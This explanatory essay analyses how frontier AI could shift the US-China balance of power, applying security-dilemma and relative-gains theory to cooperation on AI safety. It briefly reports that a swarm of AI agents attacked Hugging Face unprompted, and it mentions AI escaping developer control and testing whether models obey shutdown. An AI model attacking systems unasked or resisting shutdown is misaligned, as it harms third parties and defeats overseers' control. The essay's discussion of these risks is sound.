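# AI, the Balance of Power Between States, and Cooperation on AI Safety

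## Relative power, vulnerability and the price of cooperation

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may shift the balance of power, meaning the distribution of military and economic strength among states. A system that writes software well can also find flaws in an enemy's networks, and one that speeds up research can speed up weapons research too. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and focuses on the United States and China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes these two countries as the leading AI powers.

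Frontier AI creates dangers that no government can deal with alone. An accident, a criminal group with a dangerous model, or a system that escapes its developers' control could do harm far from the country where it began. Rival states therefore have reason to cooperate on safety, but they also have reason to hold back, because whatever makes a rival's AI safer may make the rival stronger. How much that matters depends largely on whether a state can use a lead in AI against another. International relations scholars developed most of the concepts for analyzing this problem between the 1970s and the 1990s, with tariffs, navies and missiles in mind.

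### AI leads, power and exploitable weaknesses

A gap in AI capability is a difference in what two states' best systems can do, while a gap in power is a difference in what the two states can make others do, or stop them doing, by force, money or threats. A lead in capability does not give a state more power by itself, though people often assume it does. A state whose model designs a better drone must still build the factory, train the crews and persuade its generals to change their plans. Distance also matters. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) treats a state's influence over another as dependent on its capabilities and the distance between them, and cites the economist Kenneth Boulding's rule that a state can bring less military strength to bear the further from home it operates.

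A state that is stronger overall may still have no good way to use its strength against a particular rival. It can do so only if the rival has an exploitable vulnerability, meaning a weakness that an opponent can reach and gain from before it disappears, with losses the opponent is willing to accept for that gain.

A state can be vulnerable to a rival even if that rival has only a small lead in AI and is weaker overall. Suppose state A's best model is two months ahead of state B's and finds a flaw in the software that B's army uses to send ammunition by rail. The software runs on machines connected to the internet, so A can reach it. B will probably find the flaw once its own models catch up, which leaves A some weeks to exploit it. A's troops are already stationed opposite an island that both states claim, and a few days of confusion on B's railways would let them land before B could send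 reinforcements. A expects sanctions and some retaliation against its own networks, but its leaders think the island is worth that.

Suppose instead that state C has a much larger lead, two years, over state D. C uses its model to discover, correctly, that a very large swarm of drones flying in a pattern D's crews have never seen would overwhelm D's air defences. But C does not have the drones, and its factories would need three years to make enough. D can watch the factories go up by satellite and needs only one year to buy more guns and interceptors. A war would also shut the strait that carries most of C's trade, and C wants nothing from D that would justify the loss, so C has no good use for its lead.

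Real governments know far less than this. D may not know how fast C's factories run or what C's model can do. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel, even when that feeling is mistaken. D may therefore arm, or walk out of talks, over a weakness that C could not have exploited.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

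D also has nobody to appeal to. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, uses the word to mean the absence of any central authority above states, and concludes that states therefore cannot guarantee they will keep their promises. Some order is still possible. Charles Lipson's *International cooperation in economic and security affairs* (1984) quotes the philosopher Brian Barry as saying that governments can form fairly stable expectations of one another, especially in economic matters.

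Jervis uses Rousseau's stag hunt to explain why states can fail to cooperate even when all of them would gain from it. If every hunter stays at his post, they catch a stag and all eat well. A hunter who chases a rabbit gets a smaller meal and leaves the others with nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but each hunter will stay only if he expects the rest to stay, and one who voices doubts about the others gives them a reason to doubt him. States are in a worse position than the hunters because a government that means well today cannot bind its successors, and because many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but any navy that large could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade. Germany's colonies and merchant ships were therefore vulnerable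 to Britain, whether or not Britain intended it.

According to Jervis, the strongest driver of the security dilemma is how much a state stands to lose if it cooperates while the other side cheats. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see, but one that a single surprise could ruin has to react to the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the Channel and stayed relaxed about upheavals on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, claimed a right to supervise its neighbours' internal politics. The American dispute over the hydrogen bomb was also about vulnerability. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was secure enough to live with a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead meant almost certain catastrophe. Much of the present argument about AI is likewise about whether a state could withstand a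 rival's lead.

A safer state is generally easier to deal with. Jervis makes an exception for a state that is safe because it is stronger than nearly all others, since it can exploit them and they will arm in response. The best partner is a state that would lose little if others cheated and a lot if cooperation collapsed. Well-defended railway software brings a state closer to that position because it protects the state without threatening others, but a commanding lead in frontier AI does not.

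Jervis argues that two things affect how severe the dilemma is. The first is whether attack or defence is easier. Suppose a state can offset each dollar that its rival spends on attacking forces with 50 cents of defence. If the rival adds $100 million, the state answers with $50 million, the rival needs only $25 million to restore its position, and the spending shrinks with each round. If each dollar takes $1.20 to offset, the replies grow to $120 million, then $144 million, and so on. The figures are only illustrative, but the reasoning is Jervis's. When attack is easier, states also gain by striking first. European governments believed in 1914 that the attacker had the advantage, but trenches and machine guns favoured the defender.

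The other condition is whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Fortresses can't be used to invade, so a state that builds only fortresses gives its neighbours some evidence of its intentions, and they get a warning if it later starts buying tanks. The distinction is less clear in practice. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds.

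| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | The most dangerous world. Contented states arm like aggressors and may strike first. | The dilemma remains, but states can often find policies that leave both secure. |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | No dilemma, though aggression can still pay. Peaceful states can arm differently and get warning of attack. | The safest world. |

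Frontier AI seems to belong in the top row. The same model can help an engineer patch a flaw and help an intruder exploit it, so a government learns little about a rival's intentions from news that the rival is training one. It is harder to say which column frontier AI belongs in, and the answer may differ between cyber operations, conventional war and nuclear forces. Jervis puts mutual nuclear deterrence in the safe column even though no one can stop the missiles, because an attacker who knows that he will be destroyed in turn has no reason to attack.

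### Relative gains

A deal that would leave both sides better off can still fail because one would gain more. The best-known statement of this problem, called the problem of relative gains, is Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Realists such as Grieco treat the struggle for security under anarchy as the central fact of world politics. His opponents, the neoliberal institutionalists, accepted that anarchy makes cooperation harder but thought that states care mainly about their own gains and that international institutions can help them work together. Grieco replied that a state under anarchy wants above all to stop others from improving their position relative to its own. For example, Open University teaching material on China and the United States says that either country might give up economic growth, or a good trade deal, because it worries about what the other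 would gain in security.

Grieco put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k, which is always above zero, measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two gains. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap, which lowers U if the rival gains more and raises it if the state does.

Suppose the leading AI power and its rival plan a joint safety project, say a shared method for testing whether a model will obey a shutdown order. The leader gains 4 from it, in accidents avoided. The rival gains 7, because it avoids the same accidents and also learns something about how the leader builds its models. For the leader,

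U = 4 − k(7 − 4) = 4 − 3k

which is above zero only if k is below 4/3, or about 1.33. At k = 1 the project is still worth 1 to the leader. At k = 2 it is worth −2, and the leader refuses a project that would have made it safer. The rival's side of the sum is 7 + 3k, which is positive whatever k is, so the decision rests with the leader. The design of the project matters a great deal here. If the two sides can strip out enough of what the rival learns to bring its gain down from 7 to 5, the leader accepts at any k below 4, three times the earlier limit.

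Lieshout shows that Grieco's formula does not match Grieco's own claim that a state will turn down an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more. If a state expects 25 from a deal, its partner expects 60, and k is 0.7, then U = 25 − 0.7(60 − 25) = 0.5, and the state accepts. Lieshout's more serious complaint is that Grieco ignores what happens if there is no deal. A state that faces certain destruction by an enemy will join an ally against that enemy, however much more the ally stands to gain.

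The complaint applies directly to AI safety. If an accident were certain without the joint project and would leave each side 5 worse off, refusing would be worth −5 to the leader instead of 0. The leader would then accept whenever 4 − 3k is greater than −5, that is, whenever k is below 3. A danger that hits both sides makes the leader willing to tolerate a good deal more unevenness. How much more depends on how likely the accident is and whether the project would prevent it, and governments may disagree about both.

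Steven Miller's *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) objects to the contrast between a state's own gains and its relative gains. His example is the 1993 agreement between China and India on their disputed border, which confirmed the existing line. China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted, and later goodwill does not change how they divided the land. Miller calls the goodwill a dividend, separate from the division of land. This distinction is useful for AI. If two states agree to limit compute (the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems), a higher limit for one is a relative loss for the other. A reduction in accidents is a dividend from which both can benefit fully.

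### When the gap in gains matters

Grieco's formula doesn't explain why k, a state's sensitivity to a rival's gains, is high for some governments and close to zero for others. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) argues that the difference comes from the constraints states face and need not come from their preferences. The states in its model want only to do well for themselves. If the losses from fighting are small enough for force to be worth using, a partner that gains more now can later turn the difference into a military advantage, and a state that foresees this will refuse the deal. If the losses are too large, the partner can't use its extra gain against the state, and the same state with the same preferences will accept.

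James Fearon reaches a related result in a working paper on bargaining over territory. When an extra piece of land raises a state's chance of winning a war only slightly, bargaining settles on a stable division almost regardless of who held what at the start. Applied to AI knowledge, this reasoning suggests that the prospects for sharing a given piece of it depend on how much it would improve the rival's chance of winning. A method of testing shutdown orders may improve that chance very little.

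On Powell's reading, k depends on whether the rival could use its gains to do harm, and so on how exploitable the state's vulnerability is. State B, whose railways lie open to attack, has good reason to set a high k on any deal that improves A's models. D can set a lower k, although C is much further ahead. The more exploitable the gap, the more a state must gain before it will cooperate. Under the formula, if the rival will gain 7, a state with k = 0.5 must gain more than 2.33 to accept, one with k = 2 more than 4.67, and one with k = 5 more than 5.83. As k rises, the required gain approaches the rival's own, so a very sensitive state will accept almost nothing short of an even split.

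Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agrees that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation when there are only two states, but argues that it matters much less when there are more. The joint project shows roughly why. Suppose a third state of similar weight takes no part and gains nothing, and the leader compares its own gain with the average gain of the other two. The leader still loses ground to the second state, but it gains more on the third. Its gain of 4 exceeds the others' average of 3.5, so the project now improves its relative position and it accepts at any value of k.

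Snidal also finds that concern for relative gains matters much less when the situation, before that concern is taken into account, is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. In a stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. How much relative gains matter for cooperation on AI safety therefore depends heavily on which game it resembles. A government that believes a rushed system could escape anyone's control may see a stag hunt, while one that expects to win the race and control the result will see a prisoner's dilemma, or no reason to cooperate at all.

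*The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993) is an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal. Grieco argued that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realist case. He thought Powell's model was better but said it leaves out other important reasons for states to watch each other's gains. Both objections have some force for AI. Snidal's argument is strongest when a state has many rivals of similar power, but at the frontier of AI the United States and China mostly measure themselves against each other. Snidal himself allows that relative gains may shape cooperation when a few states are the central actors. Powell's model focuses on the threat of war, but a rival can also apply pressure without fighting, for instance by withholding a technology, so k, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, need not fall to zero even when war would be very destructive.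 Powell's account is still more useful for AI, because it gives a government something specific to check, which is what the other side could do with its gains.

A rival that can do nothing with its gains this year may be able to use them in three years. Powell (2004) finds that large, rapid shifts in relative power can lead to costly conflict because a state cannot bind itself not to use power it will hold later, which is known as the commitment problem.

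### What states might agree on

"Cooperation on AI" covers activities that require very different sacrifices. Sharing AI research means exchanging results that help people build better systems. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's research laboratory in China, where a team introduced deep residual networks in 2015 and greatly advanced the field. Safety cooperation is work by two or more states to reduce accidents, misuse or loss of control. Arms control limits what states may build, deploy or use, as the Washington naval agreements did for warships between the world wars.

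Joint research is meant to transfer ability, so the party that is behind will often gain more. In safety cooperation, any such transfer is a side effect. Bucknall and colleagues worry that joint safety work may push the whole frontier forward or help a rival catch up. Only the second widens the gap between W and V in Grieco's terms, though a leader that wants to be the sole owner of new capabilities will dislike both. Arms control need not transfer any ability, but it requires each side to give something up and to believe that the other has done so. This raises the transparency-security trade-off, because inspection strict enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can use.

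States can also do any of these things separately or jointly. Bucknall and colleagues define coordination as acknowledging shared views or pursuing common goals independently and in parallel, and collaboration as pursuing shared goals jointly. They use cooperation for both, and note that scholars have not settled on how to use the three words. The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed common intentions on AI, is coordination because it set up no joint work. The American and British AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that study and test AI models, collaborated when they ran a joint testing exercise.

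Coordination usually exposes less information than collaboration does. Two governments can each promise to test their own models for the same dangers without sharing any code. But neither sees whether the other has run the tests, so a state that would suffer badly from being cheated may place little value on the promise. Collaboration lets each side watch the other's work, but watching also reveals the other's methods.

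A leading state can sometimes share safety knowledge while giving up little of its advantage. Bucknall and colleagues describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. This made the Soviet arsenal safer but gave the Soviet Union very little it could use against the United States, because early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons themselves. The United States also had an interest in preventing an accidental Soviet detonation, which would have been dangerous for Americans too.

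## The view that an AI lead is decisive and should be protected

The United States gave up very little when it explained a safety lock for warheads to the Soviet Union. People who think a lead in AI could be decisive expect few agreements on AI to require so little. They argue that AI will speed up economic growth and scientific research, and that a state can turn both into military strength. A lead may also widen by itself as AI takes over the work of building better AI. On this view, a hostile state that got ahead would use its position against others, and cooperation would help it get ahead by giving away the advantages that make up the lead. They conclude that the United States and its allies should stay ahead and share little with rivals.

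### From Bostrom to the AI Action Plan

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant a technological and general superiority great enough for one actor to dominate the world. He thought that whether a single project would gain this advantage depended largely on how fast AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days, the front-runner would probably finish before anyone else had begun, but if it took decades, several projects would probably advance side by side. Bostrom also saw that an actor might have such an advantage and not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to rule the world.

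Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected automated researchers to make a decade's worth of progress in algorithms in a year or less. He argued that a lead of a few years in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would then resemble the technological advantage of the American-led coalition over Iraq in 1991. He wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets much more closely, and thought that a comfortable lead would let them use some of that time to work on safety.

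The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's technical standards and collect the economic and military benefits. The plan therefore calls for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and power plants, exports of American AI to allies, and stricter enforcement of chip controls against adversaries. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy sympathetic to the plan, expects the competition to depend largely on which power innovates and spreads its AI abroad fastest. By September 2026, President Trump had said that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*).

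### Growth

Economic growth is the slowest way for AI to add to a state's power, though it may matter most in the end. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), observes that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

Suppose two states start with equal economies. One makes good use of AI and grows at 5% a year, while the other grows at 2%. After ten years the first economy has grown by a factor of 1.05¹⁰, or 1.63, and the second by 1.02¹⁰, or 1.22, so the first is about 34% larger. If both states spend 2% of their output on their armed forces, the richer state's military budget is larger by the same proportion. The poorer state can match it by spending 2.7% of its output, which would be unpopular but feasible.

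A decisive gap would take much faster growth. Pruet and colleagues cite a model by the research group Epoch AI in which world productivity doubles in three years. The model assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, needs only 2,500 times more computing than the largest training runs so far. If one economy doubled every three years while its rival grew at 2% a year, it would be about eight times larger after a decade. The rival would then have to spend more than 16% of its output on its military to match the larger economy spending 2%. But Epoch AI's figure is for the whole world, and a gap like this would open only if one state kept most of the gains.

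### Research, planning and weapons

AI could change the military balance sooner by speeding up research. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at today's pace, before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had first deployed. Private firms would pay for much of the acceleration. American private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, while the Pentagon's 2025 budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion.

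Nobody knows whether AI will greatly speed up science. Pruet and colleagues quote the Microsoft chief executive's goal of compressing 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that AI could slow science down if it improves the predictions of wrong theories and researchers therefore keep those theories longer. Pruet and colleagues think the case for a large effect is getting stronger, but they find very few measurements of the effect.

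AI might also help one side to out-plan the other. Pruet and colleagues describe traps, in which a move looks attractive until some steps later. Suppose a plan for moving supplies goes wrong only at the tenth step. A staff whose AI can reliably look eight steps ahead may fall into the trap, and an opponent whose AI can look twelve steps ahead can set it. Improving from eight steps to nine would not help the first staff, because it needs to look ten steps ahead to avoid the trap. A small gap in ability could therefore matter a great deal at some points and very little at others.

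Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, expects most of these routes to become available at the same time. In a June 2026 essay, he pictures powerful AI as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre. It could assign 10 million of them each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence work. He thinks a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

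The marines in this comparison already have their rifles, but Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that a fleet of drones also needs minerals, factories and trained units. Ten million virtual engineers might speed up that work but would still need machines and materials, so the comparison works best for weapons made entirely of software.

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, describes two kinds of military advantage that AI could bring. Jim Mitre works at RAND, an American research organisation, and based this Senate testimony on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. The first kind is a "wonder weapon" that appears suddenly and favours whoever gets it first, such as a cyberattack that completely disables the victim's ability to respond with its own cyberattack. The second is a systemic shift, in which AI changes what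 wins wars, for instance by making forces easier to find or by favouring large numbers of weapons over precise ones. Mitre notes that adopting a military technology has historically mattered more than making the breakthrough.

The two possibilities require different policies. If a wonder weapon is coming, being first by a few months could be worth almost any sacrifice, and secrecy is essential. If AI brings a systemic shift, a government gains more from retraining its forces and changing what it buys than from hiding a model that its rival will match next year. Mitre wants the American government to look for ways to build a wonder weapon and also to prepare for a Chinese lead. Doing both is sensible when nobody can say which possibility is more likely, but this advice is no reason to assume that a wonder weapon exists.

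### Whether a lead compounds

Most of these advantages would be short-lived if the rival caught up within a few months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, explains how a lead might last. A developer with more compute can run more experiments and so find better training methods. Those methods produce better models, which help with the next round of research. Anthropic concludes that an advantage in compute grows into an advantage in algorithms and then into a durable lead. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act soon.

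A lead that stays the same in months can still grow in the amount of progress it represents. Suppose the leader's first generation of models takes 12 months to build, and each generation makes research 25% faster, so the next one takes a fifth less time. The follower has the same abilities but starts a year later. After two years the leader has finished two generations and the follower one. After three years the leader has finished four and the follower two, and after four years the leader has finished seven and the follower four. The follower is still one year behind, but the gap has grown from one generation to three.

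The loop keeps accelerating only if each model speeds up research by more than the work needed for the next one grows. If each generation takes 25% more work than the last, the extra work cancels the speedup, so every generation takes a year and the leader stays one generation ahead. If the follower can also copy some of the leader's results, the lead shrinks.

AI is doing a growing share of AI research and development, according to the developers' own figures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. In a post that same month on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and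 Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

A quarter of the work is far from a self-sustaining loop. If AI did 26% of a project instantly, while people took as long as before over the remaining 74% and could not do any of it in parallel, the project would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be smaller, because people have to check the AI's work, or larger, because AI also helps with the work it does not lead. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an article on the blog Noahpinion, similarly accepts that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research has empirical support, but finds it less clear how much this will accelerate AI capabilities.

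Even a strong feedback loop would not necessarily favour the leader. Chinese developers can also use AI in their research, and Anthropic complains that they use American models to do so. For the lead to compound, the leader must keep its best models away from the follower or have far more compute to run them on. Anthropic is counting on compute, and cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

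### Why a rival's lead would be dangerous

Anthropic fears a Chinese lead partly because of what the Chinese state already does with weaker systems. It cites facial recognition and mass surveillance in Xinjiang, the hacking of companies and government agencies, and the army's use of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, China could have used it to get further into American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

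The Mythos case is the stronger evidence, because it involves a specific ability, a target, and a period when only one side has that ability. Repression in Xinjiang shows what the Chinese government will do to people under its control, but not whether it would attack a nuclear-armed rival. Bauschard says that Amodei's argument jumps from "China might lead in AI" to "China could militarily dominate democracies" without saying which capability China would lead in, by how much, or for how long. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes American policy for coming to rest on the fear that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages".

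A defender of the lead can rely on the commitment problem alone, without proving that China's leaders plan an attack, because China cannot guarantee how it would use a lead later. The United States cannot guarantee this either, so a Chinese official who accepts the argument has just as much reason to fear an American lead.

### How a lead leaks

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers smuggle in chips and rent computing power in data centres abroad. It says they also practise distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities, and open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting these developers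 because it competes with them.

If these reports are right, rivals are gaining on the leader through smuggling, cloud computing and the sale of AI services, none of which is safety cooperation. A government could close all these channels and still discuss with a rival how to stop a model from resisting shutdown. The argument for sharing little is therefore much stronger for chips and model access than for safety research, where it depends on showing in each case what the rival would learn. Anthropic supports dialogue with Chinese experts on AI safety, and thinks such talks will go best when the United States has a large lead.

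Secrecy may also preserve a lead for less time than its supporters hope. Pruet and colleagues recall that Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, until outsiders discovered it independently. A sufficiently capable AI could likewise rediscover a secret algorithm without any spy or leak. If so, AI would make secrets more valuable but also reduce how long they last.

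### Amodei's coalition and the call to slow down

In his June essay, Amodei proposes that democracies form a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another against AI attacks, and reject the use of AI for repression. Cooperation is central to the plan, but other countries, including rivals, would get its benefits only by meeting the coalition's standards and joining. Amodei wants joining to become steadily more attractive than staying out until, ideally, the whole world has joined.

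In September he called on developers to improve their models more slowly, because AI was playing a growing part in building its successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, which Anthropic promised to accept regardless of what other companies did. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

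In this plan, the lead now also determines how much time the democracies can spend on safety. According to Bauschard, Amodei's condition is that they slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei still supports limits on chip exports, protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation.

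Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But in May Anthropic estimated, with some uncertainty, that the American lead was "at least several months". If the lead is eight months, the democracies can't slow down by a year without falling behind. They would have to widen the lead first or persuade China to slow down too. Amodei's condition that the democracies stay ahead therefore makes China's cooperation more valuable, unless the export controls work very well.

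China may not be willing. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times as calling the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in technology. Falcucci is milder in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to the Straits Times. He accepts that Amodei's case for export controls may be sound, but doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a grave danger. He suggests starting from what both sides stand to lose.

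### Which premises the policy needs

"A lead is decisive" and "protect the lead" often appear together, but they depend on different things.

| Premise | Does "a lead is decisive" need it? | Does "protect the lead" need it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI speeds up growth or research | Yes, by a very large amount | Yes, by a useful amount |
| The leader can turn this into military power | Yes, before rivals catch up or find an answer | Yes, to some degree |
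| The lead compounds | Yes, unless a brief lead is enough | No |
| A hostile state would use a lead | No | Yes, or at least that it might |
| Cooperation leaks the lead | No | Only for policies that restrict cooperation |

A government can protect a lead without believing that it will ever be decisive. Better cyber defences and a larger share of the world market are worth having even if China catches up every year, and the case for the AI Action Plan depends on little more than these benefits. But if a lead is merely useful, the government should be ready to trade part of it for something worth more, such as a lower chance of a disaster. Only a lead that is close to decisive could justify refusing nearly every such trade.

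Someone could think that a lead would be decisive and still oppose trying to get one, perhaps because they believe that no government should have that much power or that the attempt would start a war. RAND (2026) adds that the value of AI depends on how much its benefits exceed the harm from accidents and misuse. A state that stays ahead by skipping safety work could lose more from its own systems than it gains on its rival.

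### Using a lead before the rival responds

In Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028, America's overwhelming advantage is "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Bauschard thinks that China could see its time to act running out and act before the advantage became permanent. Both could be right at different times, because a state that expects to fall behind next year still has something to gain from acting now, but may be deterred once it is hopelessly behind.

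Pruet and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a simple case with two states. The leader in AI can race ahead or agree to rough parity. The other state is permanently behind and can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If AI improves gradually as developers add resources, the weaker state loses more by attacking than by waiting, but if AI improves abruptly and the leader would soon gain a decisive advantage, waiting could leave the weaker state worse off than a war would. A more convincing claim that a lead is decisive therefore gives the other side more reason to act first.

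A rival can also respond without attacking. It can disconnect vulnerable systems, disperse its forces, copy the leader's methods or buy weapons that make the leader's new ones less effective. New factories and large deployments give the rival warning, but a discovery inside a data centre may give none. Pruet and colleagues think outsiders might find such work essentially impossible to observe. The leader therefore has the best chance of using its lead before the rival responds if the advantage is secret and needs little physical construction, such as a new method of breaking into networks.

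But secrecy may also lead a rival to prepare for a wonder weapon that doesn't exist. If the rival can't see into the leader's data centres, the leader will have trouble proving that it has no such weapon. Mitre warns that what governments believe about AGI could matter as much as what it can do.

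## The view that AI advantages spread and are hard to use

People who doubt that an AI lead would be decisive think that, even if AI keeps improving, a state will gain power from it only as fast as its firms and armed forces learn to use it. They expect this to take years, while rivals copy the models within months and develop counters to the uses that prove effective.

### Diffusion through an economy

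Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the country that pulls ahead is the one that spreads general-purpose technologies most widely, even if they were invented elsewhere. These technologies, such as electricity, have uses in almost every industry, but the gains come late because each industry has to work out its own uses, train people and replace old equipment. Ding disagrees with the many explanations of why great powers rise that focus on which country invented the key machines or dominated the newest industry.

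One of Ding's cases is Britain in the Industrial Revolution. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he attributes Britain's rise to the slow spread of ironworking and machinery through its whole economy, rather than to the rapid growth of cotton textiles, which people often credit. The Netherlands and France did not match this spread, and Ding's explanation is mostly about skills. France had distinguished scientists and excellent schools for a small number of engineers, but Britain had many more ordinary mechanics who could build a machine from a drawing and repair it when it broke.

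A country with worse AI can therefore gain more from it if more of its workers use it well. Suppose country A's model raises the productivity of workers who use it well by 30%, but only 10% of the country's workers do. Country B's model raises their productivity by only 20%, but 40% of the country's workers use it well. Output rises by about 3% in A and 8% in B.

Ding's view still allows for one country to gain an advantage. In an interview with The Wire China, he argues that the United States is better than China at diffusing key technologies, and in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) he still puts implementation ahead of innovation. If he is right, AI could strengthen the United States relative to China for decades, but slowly enough for China to notice and respond. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* is less certain that diffusion favours the United States.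 It notes that China's freely downloadable models cost less to run and let customers keep their data at home, which helps them spread in China and abroad.

The theory is about growth across a whole economy, but some uses of AI don't require such growth. An intelligence agency that wants to find a flaw in a rival's railway software needs a good model, some computers and perhaps fifty people. Ding's history is therefore a good reason to doubt that a few months' lead will transform the economic balance, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could matter in cyber operations.

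### What an armed force has to change

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, studied the same problem in armed forces. His book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Cost is less of an obstacle when civilian markets pay for much of the development. Reorganising is easier for forces that experiment a lot, define their job broadly and have had little time to form fixed habits.

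Adopting the aircraft carrier took both money and reorganisation. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flat deck in 1918, but the Royal Navy used aircraft largely to scout for its battleships. Japan and the United States made carrier aircraft their main striking force, which required training pilots and deck crews, writing new tactics, and promoting aviators over officers who had spent their careers on battleships. Few other navies ever managed this. Horowitz expects innovations this demanding to spread slowly and benefit the states that adopt them early, while cheap and easy ones spread quickly and give their inventors little lasting advantage.

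AI seems easy for armies to acquire but hard for them to use well. Companies develop most of it for civilian customers, so an army can buy or copy a good model far more easily than a stealth bomber. But an army that buys an AI planner and still sends every plan through four headquarters will lose much more time waiting for signatures than the planner saves. If Horowitz's theory holds for AI, armies will differ more in how willing their generals are to give up such habits than in which models they have.

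Rivals also look for ways to counter an innovation. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger 2025) gives the example of Ukraine, where both sides have answered drones with targeted jamming and simple nets. Any system that gives one side a significant advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army using AGI would have to keep replacing what it lost. The speed of its factories would then limit how much its AI could do.

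Weisiger also doubts that a brilliant planner could win easily. Armies at war learn to be unpredictable, and an opponent that varies its moves will sometimes beat even a perfect intelligence. He points out that Germany's attack on France in 1940 was a gamble, because the French and British could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. A better planner could have told Germany that this was the best gamble available, but the attack could still have failed.

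Russia and Ukraine are close enough in technology to copy and jam each other's drones, so their war is good evidence about the United States and China if the gap between those two stays small. It is less useful evidence about a state several years behind. Weisiger himself expects AI to widen the gap between armies that have adapted to it and those that have not. The sceptics' case is therefore weaker for most governments than for the two leading powers.

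### AI as normal technology

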